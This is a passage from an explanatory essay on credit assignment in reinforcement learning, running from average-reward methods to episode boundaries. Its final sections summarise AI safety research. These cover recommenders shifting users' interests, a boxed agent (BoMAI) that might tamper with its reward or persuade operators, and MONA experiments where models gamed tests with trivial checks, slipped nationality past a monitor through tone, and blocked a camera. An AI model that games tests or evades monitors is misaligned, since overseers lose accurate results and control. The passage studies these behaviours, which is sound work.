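$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} - g + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t).$$

$V$ then gives *relative values*, and only the differences between states matter, so we can set the value of Good to 0. The best policy for the machine averages 7.5 a day. On a Worn morning, a service costs 5 and makes the machine Good the next day, so the value of Worn is $-5 - 7.5 + 0 = -12.5$. This is consistent with a value of 0 for Good, because $10 - 7.5 + 0.2 \cdot (-12.5) = 0$.

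If the agent runs the Worn machine for one more day and then returns to the best policy, the value is $4 - 7.5 - 12.5 = -16$. Servicing is therefore better by 3.5, although its reward that day is 9 lower. Postponing the service gives a reward of 4 today but delays all later rewards by a day, and the average reward is 7.5 per day.

*Actor-critic* methods use the TD error as the credit for each action. The actor is the policy, and it makes an action more likely if the TD error is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a correct critic for the best policy, the workshop's TD errors are:

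| State and action | Next morning | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Good, run | Good | +2.5 |
| Good, run | Worn | −10 |
| Good, service | Good | −12.5 |
| Worn, service | Good | 0 |
| Worn, run | Worn | −3.5 |

The agent finds out by the next morning that running a Worn machine was a mistake. When a Good machine wears out, the error is −10, but this is bad luck, and the errors of +2.5 on the other four days in five cancel it out.

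In the earlier example with noise at every step, an agent needed 800 episodes of 100 steps per alternative to detect an effect of 1. With a correct critic, only one step's noise would remain, so 8 trials per alternative would be enough. The agent first has to learn the critic from equally noisy rewards, but it can pool its experience, because every visit to a state improves the estimate of that state's value, however the agent got there.

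A wrong critic does little harm if the agent uses it only as a baseline, because a state-dependent baseline doesn't change the average update. But if the agent bootstraps from the critic, the critic's errors also affect how much credit each action gets.

### Q-learning

*Q-learning* does without a separate actor. The agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state and corrects it by a small fraction of

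$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+1}, a') - Q(S_t, A_t).$$

Taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will take the best-looking action next, whatever it actually does. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy while following another, which researchers call *off-policy* learning. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) points out that the data could even come from human experts.

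They analyse the average-reward version, *RVI Q-learning*, named after an older planning method called relative value iteration. It subtracts an estimate of the best achievable average reward from each reward. For the machine it should arrive at these values, apart from a constant that is the same for all four:

| | Run | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −12.5 |
| Worn | −16 | −12.5 |

An agent with this table only has to pick the larger number in each row.

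### What the critic has to see

These methods need no resets, but they need a state that captures everything relevant to future rewards. Suppose that on Monday the agent chooses between good oil and cheap oil. The machine looks and earns the same until Friday, when cheap oil makes it break down. On Tuesday the critic gets the same input in both cases and predicts the same return, so both oils get the same credit on Monday, however much experience the agent has. REINFORCE gets this right on average, because it credits Monday's choice with Friday's reward directly.

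Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) tested agents on a task of this kind in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. The agent made one choice, passed through states that looked alike, and received a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1 at the end. An agent that bootstrapped after three steps, while the states still looked alike, could not learn a good estimate. An agent that used complete returns did learn, but its performance fell when the experimenters added noise to the rewards along the way.

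The state could include more detail, such as the whole history, so that Monday's oil is part of Tuesday's state. But the agent has to visit states repeatedly, and no complete history ever occurs twice. The agent corrects $Q(s,a)$ only when it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and with random outcomes no finite number of corrections guarantees the exact value. Q-learning with a table is therefore certain to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, which becomes harder as the state includes more detail.

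### How much the states must connect

Earlier proofs for RVI Q-learning required a unichain process. Wan and colleagues extended them to weakly communicating processes, such as the machine.

In such processes, several sets of relative values can be correct. Suppose an agent can work in either of two towns. Each pays 1 a day, and moving takes a day without pay, so the best average reward is 1 a day from either town. The equation for the relative values holds as long as the two towns' values differ by at most 1, and every solution leads to a policy with the best average. Wan and colleagues prove that RVI Q-learning converges to a set of such solutions, not necessarily to a single one.

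*Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) extended the result to processes whose steps take varying amounts of time. Under additional conditions on the step sizes and on how often the agent updates each entry, the algorithm converges to a single solution, which depends on the agent's experience.

*On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) cites an observation by Bartlett and Tewari that weakly communicating processes are the broadest class in which some algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy with the best average reward from a single stream of experience, without resets. Outside this class, an early action may cut the agent off from the best states before it has learned about them. Actor-critic methods usually need stronger conditions. Wan and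 colleagues note that the theory behind these methods requires conditions such as an ergodic process, because the average reward has to change smoothly with the policy.

A method that converges in the limit may still take too long. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) gives a rate for weakly communicating processes. Its measure of difficulty includes the *diameter*, the average time an agent needs to travel between the two most distant states by the fastest route. One machine has a diameter of five days, the average time for a Good machine to wear out. A workshop with 100 machines has a diameter of only about 24 days, because the agent can service the machines that should be Good and run those that should be Worn. But the workshop has about $10^{30}$ states, too many for any agent to fill in a table of them. The agent would need a neural network or a similar method that generalises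 between states, and Wan and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for such methods.

### Subtracting the average reward

Most practical critics discount rewards, which causes a numerical problem in continuing tasks. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split the discounted value of a state into three parts:

$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + \tilde{V}(s) + e_\gamma(s).$$

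The first part is the same for every state, $\tilde{V}$ is the relative value, and the last part vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the machine under its best policy, this gives:

| $\gamma$ | Value of Good | Value of Worn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77.1 | 64.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.99 | 752.1 | 739.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.999 | 7,502.1 | 7,489.6 | 12.5 |

Only the difference matters for choosing actions. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a 1% error in the value of one state is about six times as large as this difference.

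*Reward centering* subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the large part that all state values share. Naik and colleagues tested it on a queuing problem, where Q-learning with centered rewards did not get worse as $\gamma$ approached 1. Centering also makes an agent insensitive to a constant added to all rewards.

The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running mean, but this measures the policy the agent is following, which may not be the one it wants to evaluate. In one test, the evaluated policy had an average reward of 0.25, while the running mean settled at about 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.25 makes every value wrong by 25. Naik and colleagues therefore developed another version that updates the average from TD errors. This corrects the mismatch if the agent sometimes takes each action that the evaluated policy would take.

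Later results mostly favour centering, but not always this second version. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) finds that it removes much, but not all, of the common part. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) cites evidence that the running mean can work just as well for one popular off-policy algorithm, and reports that performance still declines in some tasks when $\gamma$ is large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) traces an instability in the TD-error version to how programs compute the error for a batch of data, and shows that computing it differently reduces the instability.

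*Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained critics for a fixed policy on a simulated pendulum, using one unbroken stream. The critics violated their own equation by at most 0.04 to 0.07 with centered rewards, and by 0.56 to 0.61 with raw rewards. *ReBound* (2026) uses centering in a driving agent that keeps learning after collisions. Centering makes values easier to learn when the assumptions about states and visits hold, but it does not weaken those assumptions.

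### Hindsight credit assignment

A critic predicts what will follow an action. *Hindsight credit assignment* (HCA) starts from the outcome and estimates how likely it is that a particular action led to it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed HCA partly because eligibility traces give recent actions more credit just for being recent.

Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $x$, and let $h_k(a \mid x, y)$ be the probability that it took $a$ in $x$, given that it was in state $y$ after $k$ steps. By Bayes' rule,

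$$\frac{h_k(a \mid x,y)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{state } y \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{state } y \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid x)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the action made no difference to reaching $y$, above 1 if it helped and below 1 if it hindered. The agent multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state where it earned that reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the average of these weighted rewards, plus the action's immediate reward, is the correct value of the action.

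Take the workshop that starts every Monday with a Worn machine, services it with probability 0.5 and then runs it for the rest of the week. If the machine is Good on Thursday, the agent must have serviced it, so the ratio is 2 for servicing and 0 for running. If it is Worn on Thursday, the ratios are about 0.53 and 1.47. Thursday's reward therefore counts as follows:

| Thursday's state | Probability | Reward | Counted for servicing | Counted for running |
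|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.32 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Worn | 0.68 | 4 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | | | 7.84 | 4 |

These averages exactly equal Thursday's expected earnings after a service and after a day of running. The agent also learns about both actions from every week, whichever it took on Monday. This partly fills the second gap in the feedback, the missing information about alternatives. In another test by Harutyunyan and colleagues, an agent could take a shortcut to the goal but rarely did. HCA estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately than ordinary methods.

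HCA does not need credit to fade with time. In the task where the states looked alike, the version that conditions on future states was the most robust to noise. That version still needs final states that the agent can tell apart, and it did not help in a test that hid the relevant state. The version that conditions on the total return did help in that test, but Meulemans, Schug and colleagues report in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that it is biased in many relevant environments.

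The agent must also learn the hindsight probabilities. This is an ordinary prediction problem, because the record shows which action the agent took. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises the question of how to learn these probabilities from limited data. The probabilities also depend on the policy, so they become outdated when it changes.

### COCOA

Meulemans and colleagues found that HCA can lose its advantage when states are detailed. If the workshop's state included a log of all the agent's actions, every later state would reveal Monday's action with certainty. The agent would then give that action full credit for every later reward, as REINFORCE does. Camera images can have a similar effect, since almost any action changes some detail of the picture.

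Their method, *Counterfactual Contribution Analysis* or COCOA, asks whether the agent would still have got the *reward* if it had acted differently, instead of whether it would have reached the same state. For a rewarding outcome $u$, the contribution of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1,$$

where $P(a \mid s,u)$ is the probability that the agent took $a$ in $s$, given that it later met $u$. A contribution of 0 means that the action was irrelevant. The outcome can be the reward itself or a description of the object that provides it.

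HCA and COCOA treat the workshop's Friday grant of 100 differently if it arrives as a separate reward on Friday morning. HCA counts it as 200 for servicing and 0 for running if the machine is Good at that moment, and as about 66 and 134 if it is Worn. These figures average 100 for both actions, so the differences cancel in the long run but add noise. COCOA gives the grant a contribution of 0 every week, because it would have arrived anyway.

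Meulemans and colleagues prove that COCOA's gradient is correct on average if its contributions are correct and the outcome contains all the information about the reward that earlier actions could provide. In a simplified setting with one decision and one reward, using the reward itself as the outcome gives the least noisy gradient. In a task where the agent had to pick up a key long before it opened a door, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while HCA and the standard methods got worse.

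COCOA thus doesn't need credit to fade over time or a state that ignores irrelevant details, but its theory still assumes episodes in which the agent starts in a fixed state and eventually reaches a final state with no further reward. The agent also has to encounter the same kinds of outcome often enough to learn how its actions contribute to them.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) argues that HCA and COCOA still fail to separate skill from luck. In its example, the first action leads to one of two branches. The last action determines the reward in one branch, and a fair coin determines it in the other. Li, Lee and Bareinboim want a successful agent to get more credit for choosing the branch where skill mattered. Their method replays an episode with some of the actions replaced, reuses what happened wherever the state and action are unchanged, and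 draws new outcomes elsewhere. It then divides the difference in return among the actions. It learned faster than earlier methods on small tasks.

The example is a weaker objection to methods that only need to improve a policy. If the last action is random, both branches earn 0.5 on average, so the agent has no immediate reason to prefer either. Drawing new outcomes also requires a simulator or a model of the environment.

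### Demski's argument

One can reconstruct Demski's argument in *The Credit Assignment Problem* in four steps, of which he draws the last only tentatively:

1. A reward shows neither which actions earned it nor what other actions would have brought.
2. Learning to predict has neither problem.
3. Methods that supposedly need no model still contain one, such as a simulator, a division into episodes or a critic.
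4. An agent therefore needs an assumption that matches rewards to actions, such as episodes or ergodicity, or it must learn a model separately and use it to assign credit.

The first premise is true of any single reward, but an agent using REINFORCE can learn without correctly matching each reward to actions, as long as comparable situations recur often enough for the errors to cancel. Demski accepts this.

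The second premise holds only for forecasts that do not influence what they predict. A critic's predictions influence the rewards they predict, because they change the policy and the policy determines the rewards. An agent that never services its machine can learn to predict perfectly that a Worn machine earns 4 a day, but it will then have no prediction errors from which to learn about servicing. A critic therefore deals with the delay between actions and rewards, but the agent still has to explore to learn about alternatives. Bootstrapping adds another difficulty, because the agent corrects one prediction partly using another that may also be wrong.

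Demski uses "model" in two senses in the third premise. A critic is a model in the sense that it is a learned prediction, but he also calls episodes a model because they are a strong assumption about which rewards belong to which actions. If every assumption counts as a model, then all learning requires models, but that does not show that an agent has to *learn* one. REINFORCE, for example, learns no prediction in an episodic task.

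The conclusion also presents learned predictions as an alternative to the episodic and ergodic assumptions, although the two usually occur together. Q-learning and actor-critic methods learn predictions, but their guarantees require states to recur, through either resets or the environment's own dynamics. A learned critic can therefore work without episodes, as long as states still recur.

### A learner that sets its own evaluation periods

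Demski considers one method that might need neither assumption. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), Schmidhuber rejected the idea that an agent can repeat its experiments. He wrote that "life is one-way" and that the agent has to learn from events that never recur exactly.

His agent chooses instructions in a simple programming language at random, and some of these instructions change the probabilities of the others. Learning is therefore part of the agent's behaviour. It works as follows:

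1. Before each change, the agent saves the old probabilities, the time and its total reward so far.
2. The agent itself decides when a series of changes is complete. Until then, nothing evaluates it.
3. After that, a fixed routine repeatedly compares the reward per step since the series began with the reward per step since the previous surviving series began. For the oldest series, it uses the average over the agent's whole life.
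4. If the newer rate is not higher, the routine restores the old probabilities and checks the series before it.

Write $R(t)$ for the total reward up to time $t$, and $v_1 < v_2 < \cdots$ for the times at which the surviving series began. They must satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_2)}{t-v_2} < \cdots$$

The test never ends, so the routine can undo a change long after the agent made it. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), Schmidhuber adds that the agent learns to extend its evaluations until the statistics are reliable.

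He tested the method on two tasks for a billion time steps each. In one, the agent had to write the correct numbers into 30 memory cells. It averaged about 1.4 correct cells per attempt when it could not change itself, and about 23.7 by the end when it could. In the other, it had to cross a small maze, and the average crossing fell from 12,637 steps to 79.7. The first task cleared the cells after every attempt, and the second returned the agent to the start after every success, so both tasks repeated even though the agent's own memory carried over. The tests therefore do not show that the method works in a world where nothing recurs.

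The inequalities hold in any environment, because the routine enforces them. They show only that rewards came faster after each surviving change, not that the change caused the increase or that the increase will last. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, and he expects the method to help only where certain aspects of the environment "repeat themselves" and the agent's experiments do not make its knowledge useless. Demski thinks the method requires less than ergodicity, since good policies only have to be rewarded reliably enough to survive their evaluations. That seems right, but it still assumes something about how the future resembles the past.

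### When rewards fall steadily

Demski constructs a counterexample by taking any environment and subtracting the time $t$ from each reward. The best actions stay the same, but he says Schmidhuber's agent can no longer learn.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose the agent makes its first change at time $v$ and the change immediately raises the reward by $d$ per step. At a later time $t$, the reward rate since the change minus the lifetime average is

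$$v\left(\frac{d}{t} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

The change survives only while $t$ is less than $2d$. An improvement of 3.5 a day is therefore undone by day 7, however early the agent made it, and no completed improvement of this size can survive after that. Longer evaluations make the problem worse because the later period contains more of the decline.

Slower declines eventually have the same effect. If the reward falls by 0.001 a day, an improvement of 3.5 lasts for 7,000 days, or about 19 years. If rewards rise steadily instead, the routine eventually accepts harmful changes.

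The agent fails because it compares earlier periods with later ones. It could avoid this without a model by using the old policy one week and the new policy the next, choosing the order at random for each pair of weeks. If rewards fall by 1 a day, the later week averages 7 less per day, but each policy is equally likely to come second, so the decline cancels on average, as the Friday grant did for REINFORCE. With no other noise, 16 pairs of weeks are enough to detect an improvement of 3.5 per day at two standard errors.

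This remedy works only if the effects of one week have mostly faded by the next. It therefore brings back the ergodic assumption, though only for the effects of the agent's actions, not for the whole environment. If the old policy leaves a worn machine that the new policy has to repair, the comparison will favour the wrong policy.

### What a model needs to learn from

A model can assign credit even if states do not recur, as long as the same rules continue to apply. For example, an agent might service a different machine every week and never see the same one twice. If all the machines wear out faster at high speed and under heavy load, the agent can learn this from the first fifty and use it to decide when to service the next. A model could also learn that rewards fall by 1 a day and correct for this decline when judging actions.

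This is the strongest part of Demski's argument, because it describes something that neither a reset nor a recurrent state provides. But relying on the model means assuming that what the agent has learned so far will hold in situations it has not seen. AIXI, which Demski contrasts with Schmidhuber's agent, does not assume ergodicity, but it does assume that some computable model describes the environment. Demski considers even that too strong. AIXI also has to learn the correct model, and in a world with traps it may do permanent damage before it has learned where they are.

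## When episode boundaries are false

When an episode ends, the learning rule stops counting rewards towards the agent's earlier actions. This can be a mistake in two ways. A trainer may cut short a task that really goes on, so the later consequences of the agent's actions never occur in training. Or the trainer may treat episodes as separate when they affect one another, so the later consequences occur in training but the actions that caused them get neither credit nor blame.

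### Cutting a task that goes on

Suppose the workshop will keep its machine for years, but the agent practises in a simulator that stops after a few days. We can find the best policy for the simulator by working backwards from the last day. The table shows the agent's expected earnings from a Worn morning until the simulator stops, if it acts as well as possible on the following days.

| Days left | Run the Worn machine | Service it |
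|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 29.1 |

With two days left, running the machine twice earns 8, while servicing it and then running it earns $-5 + 10 = 5$. With three days left, servicing it first leaves the agent with a Good machine for two days, which is worth $10 + 0.8 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot 4 = 18.8$. After subtracting 5 for the service, the total is 13.8, compared with 12 for running the machine three times.

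In a five-day simulation, the best policy is therefore to service the machine if it is Worn on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and to run it even if it is Worn on Thursday or Friday. If the workshop followed this schedule on its real machine, it would average about 7.15 a day instead of 7.5. The loss is small because most services pay off within five days. In a two-day simulation, the agent would learn never to service the machine. If the workshop followed that policy, the real machine would soon wear out and earn 4 a day from then on.

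### An agent without a clock

So far the agent has known what day it is. If it sees only Good or Worn, it can't tell a Worn Monday from a Worn Friday, although the best action differs between them.

A Q-learning agent then receives contradictory corrections. When it runs a Worn machine on Monday, it moves its estimate for that action towards 4 plus the predicted value of Tuesday. When it does the same on Friday, it moves the same estimate towards 4 alone. The estimate settles at an average that is wrong for both days. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this average changes with the agent's behaviour. If every week starts with a Good machine, 24% of the agent's Worn mornings are Fridays when it always services Worn machines, compared with 36% when it never does. Neglecting the machine therefore makes servicing look even less worthwhile.

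REINFORCE doesn't have this problem, because it uses complete returns instead of predictions. But it still can't learn a policy that depends on the day. Over a five-day week that starts with a Good machine, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for a Worn machine | Average return per week |
|---|---|
| Always service | 39.6 |
| Never service | 40.2 |
| Service if at least three days are left | 41.6 |

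An agent without a clock does slightly better by never servicing the machine, but never servicing is the worse of the two fixed rules when the workshop keeps the machine.

Pardo and colleagues built an even simpler case where the agent can either stay where it is and get no reward or jump to a second state. The jump gives a reward of 1, but each later step gives −1, and the agent can't go back. An agent with a clock learns to wait and jump on the last step. In episodes of three or more steps, an agent without a clock can do no better than never jumping.

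### Showing the clock or looking past it

The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in what the agent observes. They compared PPO with and without this information on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps, and found that including it clearly improved results on several of them. With a discount rate of 0.99, the agent without this information often did as well at first but then stopped improving. As it got better, it reached the time limit more often and so received more contradictory returns. Without discounting, its training often broke down. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain a little extra distance.

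That is a poor habit for a robot that is supposed to keep going. If the limit exists only to make training more varied, the agent should treat the last state as one from which rewards would have continued. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. After a step to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent corrects its prediction towards

$$\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended,}\\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out.}\end{cases}$$

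Here $s'$ is the state in which the simulator stopped, not the one in which the next episode begins.

For the machine at $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values are 77.1 for Good and 64.4 for Worn. On the last day before the simulator stops, servicing a Worn machine then has a value of $-5 + 0.9 \cdot 77.1 = 64.4$, and running it has a value of $4 + 0.9 \cdot 64.4 = 62.0$. The agent therefore learns to service it even on that day, which is correct because the workshop keeps the machine.

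With this change, a Hopper agent that trained in episodes of only a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In another task, an agent pushed a cube to one target after another. It trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough for one target, and in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than an agent trained with ordinary PPO.

The change also helped with *experience replay*, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. In one maze, a larger store had made Q-learning much worse, but its size hardly mattered once the agent bootstrapped at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues argue that stored steps go out of date when the limit is handled wrongly, because the situations in which time runs out change with the policy.

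Partial-episode bootstrapping needs a critic that is reliable even for states the agent reaches only just before the cut. Pardo and colleagues therefore advise starting episodes from varied states. They also explain why many agents manage without either remedy. The agent may rarely reach the limit, its observations may contain clues about the time, or it may discount later rewards so heavily that the cut makes little difference.

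### Effects on later episodes

Now suppose the agent trains in the real workshop. The trainer still starts a new episode every Monday, but nobody replaces the machine. If the agent finds the machine Worn on Friday, running it earns 4 and servicing it costs 5, so the learning rule favours running it. The agent then starts the next week with a Worn machine and earns less.

The lower earnings don't count against Friday's action, because the rule has already ended that episode. They count towards the following week's actions instead, and although those actions didn't cause them, the error cancels on average, as it does with the Friday grant. Because the start state now depends on the policy, REINFORCE misses part of the gradient, and Huang's homogeneity condition fails too.

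An agent that learned only from the rewards within each episode would ignore its effects on later episodes. But those effects change the rewards it receives during training, so another part of the training process may still respond to them.

### How the incentive can return

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when this happens. They had in mind news recommendation systems, which are supposed to predict what users will click on but could also improve their scores by making users more predictable. Designers might hope to prevent this by training the system only on its immediate results.

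Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent can't see its previous action and its discount rate is 0, so each step is in effect a separate episode, and the agent should learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because it means the agent has learned to influence its own future when the designers intended it not to.

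With REINFORCE alone, agents almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the step size. Every learner still had a discount rate of 0, but with large populations and short intervals, they often ended up cooperating.

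This can happen in a chain of workshops, each with an agent that learns only from the current week. Every so often, head office copies the policy of the most profitable workshop to the least profitable one. Some agents happen to service Worn machines on Fridays. Their own learning rule discourages this, but they start more weeks with a Good machine, so they earn more and head office copies their policies. Head office only has to compare profits, and doesn't need to know why servicing on Fridays helps.

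The outer loop can lead learners to cooperate without adding up rewards over a longer period. In the experiments, it scored each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval, and some learners cooperated even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. When they instead used REINFORCE as the outer loop, with the total reward over the interval as its objective, learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

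Q-learning sometimes failed without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, an agent with a discount rate of 0 mostly cooperated, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same persistent failure. In the failed runs, the estimated values of the two actions stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. Whenever defecting looked better, the agent switched to it, but from the second defection onwards it earned −0.5 each time, which lowered the estimate again. These failures occurred only when the agent started with an invented memory of a bad defection and a first state in which it had supposedly just cooperated. Without this start, Q-learning always learned to defect, so the failures are weaker evidence about ordinary Q-learning than the one-in-three rate suggests.

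Krueger and colleagues also tested a countermeasure called *context swapping*, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each one leaves the consequences of its actions to the next. In the chain of workshops, the agents would change places every Monday, and an agent that serviced its machine on Friday would improve a competitor's profits. Context swapping eliminated the failures of Q-learning and reduced most of the other failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

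Swapping did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they were shown came back less often. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users shift faster. When the recommenders were at least 60% accurate, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Swapping made little difference to this, perhaps because the groups of users drifted apart and a recommender that suited one group no longer suited another. Because these effects on users were built into the simulation, it shows that an outer loop can amplify them but doesn't show how large they are on real platforms.

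So a low discount rate or a short episode is not enough to keep later consequences from affecting training as a whole. Engineers who train several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the best figures after three months do much the same as head office. They may restore an incentive they had deliberately removed from the learning rule.

### Memory and files that persist

Language-model agents often keep notes, files or databases from one task to the next, so their episodes can affect one another even if each begins with a new conversation.

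*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes tests in which four to six conversations share a database. In an early conversation, a simulated user mentions a fact and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later one, the agent needs that fact to complete a task. In early trials, some agents ignored the instruction and processed refunds immediately. The later conversation then counted as a success, although nothing the agent did in it had caused the refund. The evaluators changed the rule so that an episode succeeds only if the required change to the database happens *during* that episode. Across 9,940 episodes, 22 of the later tasks were already complete at the start, and the new rule scored all of them as failures.

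This correction is sensible for evaluating memory. As a training reward, it would still assign blame wrongly, because the later episode would fail even though the agent did nothing wrong in it, and the forbidden refund would go unpenalized. The trial shows that results can leak from one episode into another, but it doesn't show that training teaches agents to exploit the leak.

Other researchers extend credit across resets on purpose. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps the transcript of all earlier attempts at the same task. Performance is measured over the whole series, so a failed attempt can be worth making if it reveals how the task works. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a language model whose parameters stay fixed while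 its memory changes. The aim is to maximise the average score over the last few episodes, so earlier episodes matter only for what they add to the memory.

In both designs the environment resets but the agent's memory carries over, so the rewards in one episode depend on actions in earlier ones. Credit assignment therefore has to treat the whole series as one episode. A designer can't rely on calling each attempt an episode to keep the agent short-sighted.

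### A sealed room

An episode boundary that excludes later consequences from the learning rule can also be useful. If an agent gets no reward for what happens after the episode, it has less reason to interfere with the world in ways that bring benefits only later.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, developed this idea for an idealised agent called BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI plans only for the current episode. It could persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then all the rewards it plans for would be fixed, so power over the outside world would not increase those rewards.

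BoMAI learns by weighing a huge number of possible models of the world and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which happens less often as the agent has less to learn from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and meeting this assumption takes far too much computation for the method to be run.

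The room makes the agent safe only if the agent also believes that outside events can't affect its reward. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick someone outside into changing that number after the episode. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this model fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory.

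They prove that, as this penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. Their evidence is indirect. Among successful agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

The guarantee also applies only in the limit. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only informal arguments about the agent's behaviour before then and calls the design impractical. Within an episode, BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, because the operators can ask for counterarguments in the next episode and improve the procedure. That seems too optimistic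 if an operator acts on a persuasive but faulty plan in the meantime. The agent would gain nothing from the resulting harm and have no incentive to avoid it.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the episode to a single step in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and test the result on working systems. They want to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

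The agent learns only from the reward for its current action, as with a discount rate of 0. An overseer adds a reward for how useful the action looks for the future, to keep the agent from being short-sighted in practice. In the workshop, the overseer might judge a Good machine to be worth 12.5 more than a Worn one. Servicing a Worn machine would then score −5 and running it would score $4 - 12.5 = -8.5$, so the agent would service it without receiving credit for later earnings.

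This resembles learning from a critic, except that a critic learns its values from actual results, including the results of hacks, whereas the overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Approval can then support only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both:

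- *Writing tests and code.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code passed them. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
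- *Loan applications.* The same type of model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so in 70% of cases. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.
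- *Blocking a camera.* In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box fall in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box.

The first two tasks had only two steps each, and the third was a toy problem. For the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues also told the model to be a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement during training. The experiments demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how well it works over hundreds of steps.

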